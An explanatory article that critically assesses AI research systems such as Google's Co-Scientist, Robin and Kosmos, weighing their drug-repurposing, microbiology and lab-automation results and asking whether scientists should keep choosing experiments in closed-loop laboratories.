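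These experiments show that some of Co-Scientist's suggestions affect leukaemia cells, but they can't show how much the system helped, because the team tested only highly ranked drugs. Many drugs, especially cancer drugs, slow cell growth in a dish at high enough concentrations. Testing some low-ranked drugs as well, without telling the laboratory which were which, would show whether the ranking predicts success.

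### Liver scarring

The liver study began with a single prompt, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the AI co-scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes in liver scarring. Epigenomic changes are chemical changes that affect which genes are active without altering the DNA sequence. The researchers had therefore chosen both the disease and the kind of mechanism.

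Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases, which remove chemical tags from the proteins that package DNA; BRD4, which binds to those tags and promotes gene activity; and DNMT1, which adds chemical marks to DNA itself. For comparison, Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher on the team, read the literature and picked two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The researchers tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. On day 13, they added a protein that causes scarring, either alone or with a drug. The cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, also produced a fluorescent protein, so the researchers could track the scarring under a microscope over several days. At the same time, they counted cell nuclei to see whether a drug was poisoning the organoid.

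The cancer drug vorinostat, which blocks histone deacetylases, and all three BRD4 blockers prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 blocker was toxic and didn't reduce scarring. Neither of Peltz's choices worked.

This comparison favours Co-Scientist, but it is very small. If all five targets had been equally promising, both successes would still have fallen among Co-Scientist's three about 30 per cent of the time. The comparison also involves only one scientist, and another might have chosen better targets.

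The organoids make the test more realistic than a single type of cell would, but they lack immune cells, which contribute to liver disease. The researchers added each drug at the same time as the protein that causes scarring. The experiment therefore tested whether a drug prevents scarring, whereas most patients would need one that stops or reverses existing damage.

Google DeepMind says vorinostat blocked 91 per cent of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The figure refers to changes in how DNA is packaged, not to the amount of scarring. Guan and colleagues found 636 genes near which the packaging changed after they added the scarring protein, and vorinostat reduced that number by 91 per cent. Two drugs whose effects on scarring the team already knew reduced it by 94 and 100 per cent. A BRD4 blocker reduced it by only 43 per cent but still prevented scarring, so the figure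 is a poor guide to how well a drug works.

Critics questioned whether the suggestions were new. Steven O'Reilly of the British biotechnology company Alcyomics called the drugs "all well established to be antifibrotic" and added, "There is nothing new here." The remarks appear in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a 2025 *New Scientist* article. Peltz replied that two of Co-Scientist's three choices had worked and neither of his own had, even though his had more evidence to support them. Google had given him a small amount of money towards the tests.

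O'Reilly's objection is largely right about vorinostat. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered it as a treatment for liver scarring, but in the next sentence they cite earlier experiments in which it made the cells that cause scarring less active and reduced scarring in rodents. Peltz's reply is mostly about usefulness. Drugs that block EZH2 had worked in two mouse models but failed in the human organoids, so picking the right candidates from studies with mixed results is a valuable skill. Google DeepMind now says one of the successful drugs had appeared in only "a handful of papers" on the disease, so the achievement was a good literature search rather than an original idea.

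### An unpublished discovery about bacteria

In Co-Scientist's best-known success, researchers gave it a question they had already answered. Penadés, Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread among bacteria with the help of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which carries DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. The question concerned pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which contain instructions for a head but not for a tail. A tail usually fits only some bacteria, so the group wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had reached several different species.

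The group's experiments showed that cf-PICIs leave the cell as heads without tails. Outside, the heads join tails from phages released by other cells, including cells of other species, as *ay ay ay ai* explains. A head that picks up a different tail can enter a different kind of bacterium.

Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that Google asked the group to test Co-Scientist, and that the researchers wrote a question about a subject they had been thinking about for more than ten years. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The researchers had kept their results private because of a pending patent. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with various phage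 tails.

Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer. Because the finding had been kept secret, Co-Scientist is unlikely to have read the answer, but part of it was already public. The system had been given a paper the group published in 2023 on how these elements take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also use tails outside the cell.

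Co-Scientist therefore had to extend a known mechanism to a new setting. It may have reasoned well, or it may have overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. The correct answer alone doesn't show which happened, but a record of whether the system considered the limit and had a reason to reject it would help.

The people who wrote the question also knew that the answer could be reached from the published evidence, which a scientist with a new problem doesn't know. The popular comparison between two days of computing and a decade of human work is misleading, because the researchers had to do the experiments that showed which idea was right. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper".

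The system's other suggestions are a stronger argument for it. Penadés said the four lower-ranked hypotheses all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If experiments support that hypothesis, its success cannot be explained by the group already knowing the answer when it wrote the question.

LabCritics' *Google DeepMind’s Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper* reports that Calico, a company that studies ageing, has since confirmed a new Co-Scientist hypothesis about how cells respond to stress. Without a count of the hypotheses Calico tried, however, one confirmation is weak evidence of how often the system is right.

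### Robin's drug for an eye disease

Robin had more freedom than Co-Scientist in the liver study, because the scientists gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. It proposed helping retinal cells swallow debris and listed drugs that might do this. People ran the tests on cells, using a substitute for the material Robin had suggested, and the results led to ripasudil, which doctors already use as an eye drop for glaucoma. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in treated cells, and its analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

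Nature Asia describes ABCA1 only as a potential drug target and notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The main uncertainty is whether the laboratory test reflects the disease. Macular degeneration damages sight over years, while the experiment measured how much material retinal cells in a dish swallowed over a short time. If poor clearing of debris is a result of the disease and not a cause, a drug could do very well in this test and have no effect on a patient's sight. Ripasudil is already used in the eye, which should make a trial easier to start, but doctors would have to check that enough of it reaches the retina.

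### Kosmos and existing data

Kosmos, as published, works only with data that people have already collected. Mitchener and colleagues had an expert check each of its seven discoveries through an independent analysis. They count three as reproductions of human findings and four as new contributions, but "new" covers several things:

| Number of runs | What Kosmos contributed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Reproduced findings that were unpublished or appeared after the models' training data ended |
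| 1 | Reproduced a published finding without reading the paper during the run |
| 2 | Added new support for existing discoveries |
| 1 | Developed a new method of analysis |
| 1 | Made a discovery that no human researcher had identified |

The first three runs test whether Kosmos can reach a known answer independently. Its records show which papers it opened, so the team can rule out copying during a run. The team can also rule out knowledge from training in two of the runs, because their findings were unpublished when the model's training data ended. The third run reproduced the published result about connections between neurons, which a language model could have learned in training without Kosmos opening the paper during the run.

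In the brain-cooling study, Kosmos and the human researchers analysed the same measurements from the same 17 mice. Their results for how much the 15 leading chemicals had changed agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is expected if both calculated the averages correctly. The overlap in which chemicals they identified as most important is more informative, because it depended on choices in the analysis. Nine of Kosmos's top 15 were also on the human list.

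Mitchener and colleagues present the human genetic evidence about superoxide dismutase 2 and heart scarring as new. The link between the protein and the heart was probably already known, because the run appears to be one of the two that added support for existing discoveries. Human genetic evidence is still useful, because results in animals often don't carry over to people. But the genetic method assumes that the variants affect the heart only through the protein. If a variant also affects scarring in some other way, researchers may wrongly attribute that effect to the protein.

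The flippase finding is the strongest candidate for a discovery. The same pattern of gene activity appeared in a second dataset, so it is unlikely to be a chance feature of the first. But gene activity data can't show directly whether the fat molecule moves to the outside of the neuron, or whether immune cells then remove the neuron.

Researchers could measure the fat molecule on the surface of neurons from young and old mice, then restore the flippase enzymes in some old mice and see whether more neurons survive. If the neurons died at the same rate as in untreated old mice, the fall in flippases would probably be a sign of ageing rather than a cause of the neurons' death.

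### Connecting the software to laboratory equipment

In a closed loop, the system proposes an experiment, equipment carries it out, and the results influence the next proposal. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice of the next experiment as a formula. In simplified form, the system picks the action with the highest score:

score = expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

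The weights η, λ and κ set how much information, cost and risk matter. Expected information is how much the result should reduce uncertainty. If two explanations are equally likely and an experiment is certain to come out differently under each, it provides one bit of information, enough to decide between them. An experiment provides no information if both explanations predict the same result, even if a robot repeats it many times.

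People still make important decisions in such a loop, including setting the weights, defining usefulness and listing the possible actions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many automated laboratories choose values such as temperatures and concentrations within a range that people have set. These laboratories can find the best values in that range, but they can't decide that the problem needs a different method.

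The yeast laboratory at Chalmers has an unusually broad choice of hypotheses. The team gave the system about 60,000 recorded relationships concerning the yeast's traits and metabolism. A program that searches for logical rules found patterns in them, and the team combined these patterns with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A language model then helped design experiments and translate them into instructions for the equipment.

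The researchers then selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids: glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine. Robots added these to yeast under chemical stress, tracked its growth and took samples for analysis. The Brighter Side reports that caffeine slowed the yeast's growth more when arginine was added, and that a related chemical, aminoadipate, partly protected yeast from formic acid. The software generated 1,933 hypotheses, and experiments on five amino acids can't show how many of them are true.

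Human involvement in the work of Google's extended version of Co-Scientist varied by field. People led the materials work, in which the system had to find a safer way to make an MXene, a very thin material normally made by toxic etching. TechFeed reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback. The result was a layered material with important similarities to the target, but Schmidgall and colleagues write in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* that further experiments are needed to confirm its atomic structure.

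The system did better with three thin semiconductors, each of which grew at the first attempt. It wrote the recipes in minutes instead of days. According to TechFeed, people still loaded the samples by hand, and the crystals were smaller and less even than those from carefully optimised recipes. Schmidgall said that nobody yet knows whether the recipes will work in other laboratories.

In biology, the extended system used only a few images to predict how engineered bacteria would spread across a surface at different doses of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. The gene-transfer test also compared the system's answer with an unpublished one, but a numerical prediction is harder to get right by restating an idea from the literature.

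In the Google and Molecule.one project, incompatible ingredients spoiled the first round of experiments, which was meant to remove a nitrogen atom from the molecules. Neither the chemists nor the software had noticed the incompatibility beforehand. One experiment without the problematic ingredient had worked. The chemists and the software replaced the ingredient, adjusted other conditions and succeeded in 37 of the next 96 attempts. In the last cycle, six of seven reactions worked, UA.News reports.

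A system that treated the failure of the first round as evidence against the hypothesis could have abandoned a good idea. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, an AI scientist needs to be able to work out whether a failure counts against the hypothesis or comes from the procedure, an ingredient, an instrument or the analysis. A small trial before the full set of 384 might have revealed the incompatible ingredients at much lower cost.

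Successful experiments can also mislead. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, became a prominent example of automated discovery, but in January 2026 its developers published a correction to their claims about which materials were new and how the syntheses had turned out. The robots had made real substances, but people and software still had to work out what they were. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that robots, databases and learning programs can work together, and doesn't rely on its original count of new materials.

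### Whether to close the loop

*Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, an editorial in *Nature*, takes the position stated in its title. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 review by Zitnik and four colleagues, argues for closing the loop and contrasts biology with mathematics. In mathematics, a computer can often check an answer at once for almost nothing, and methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have worked well. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so a system needs to learn as much as possible from every result.

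In the arrangement Zitnik's review describes, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue, while AI continuously compares hypotheses with new results and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This is much closer to the editorial's title than the phrase "closed loop" suggests. The record would also preserve failures, which Co-Scientist rarely finds in the published literature. A later system could find that DNMT1 had failed in liver organoids and avoid proposing it again without a new reason.

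These cases give reasons both for and against having scientists continue to choose the experiments. Chemists rescued the Molecule.one project by finding a fault that the software had missed, although they had also missed it when they adjusted the original plan. In the liver study, Peltz's own choices did worse than the software's. Human involvement clearly helps when someone notices that an experiment has gone wrong, but there is little evidence that people are better than the software at choosing the next one.

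A fair test would compare a closed-loop system working alone with a scientist using the same system, and give both the same objective, equipment and number of experiments. Other researchers would judge the results without knowing whether the system or the scientist had chosen the experiments. The test would need several scientists and several runs, because a single lucky choice could decide a small comparison.
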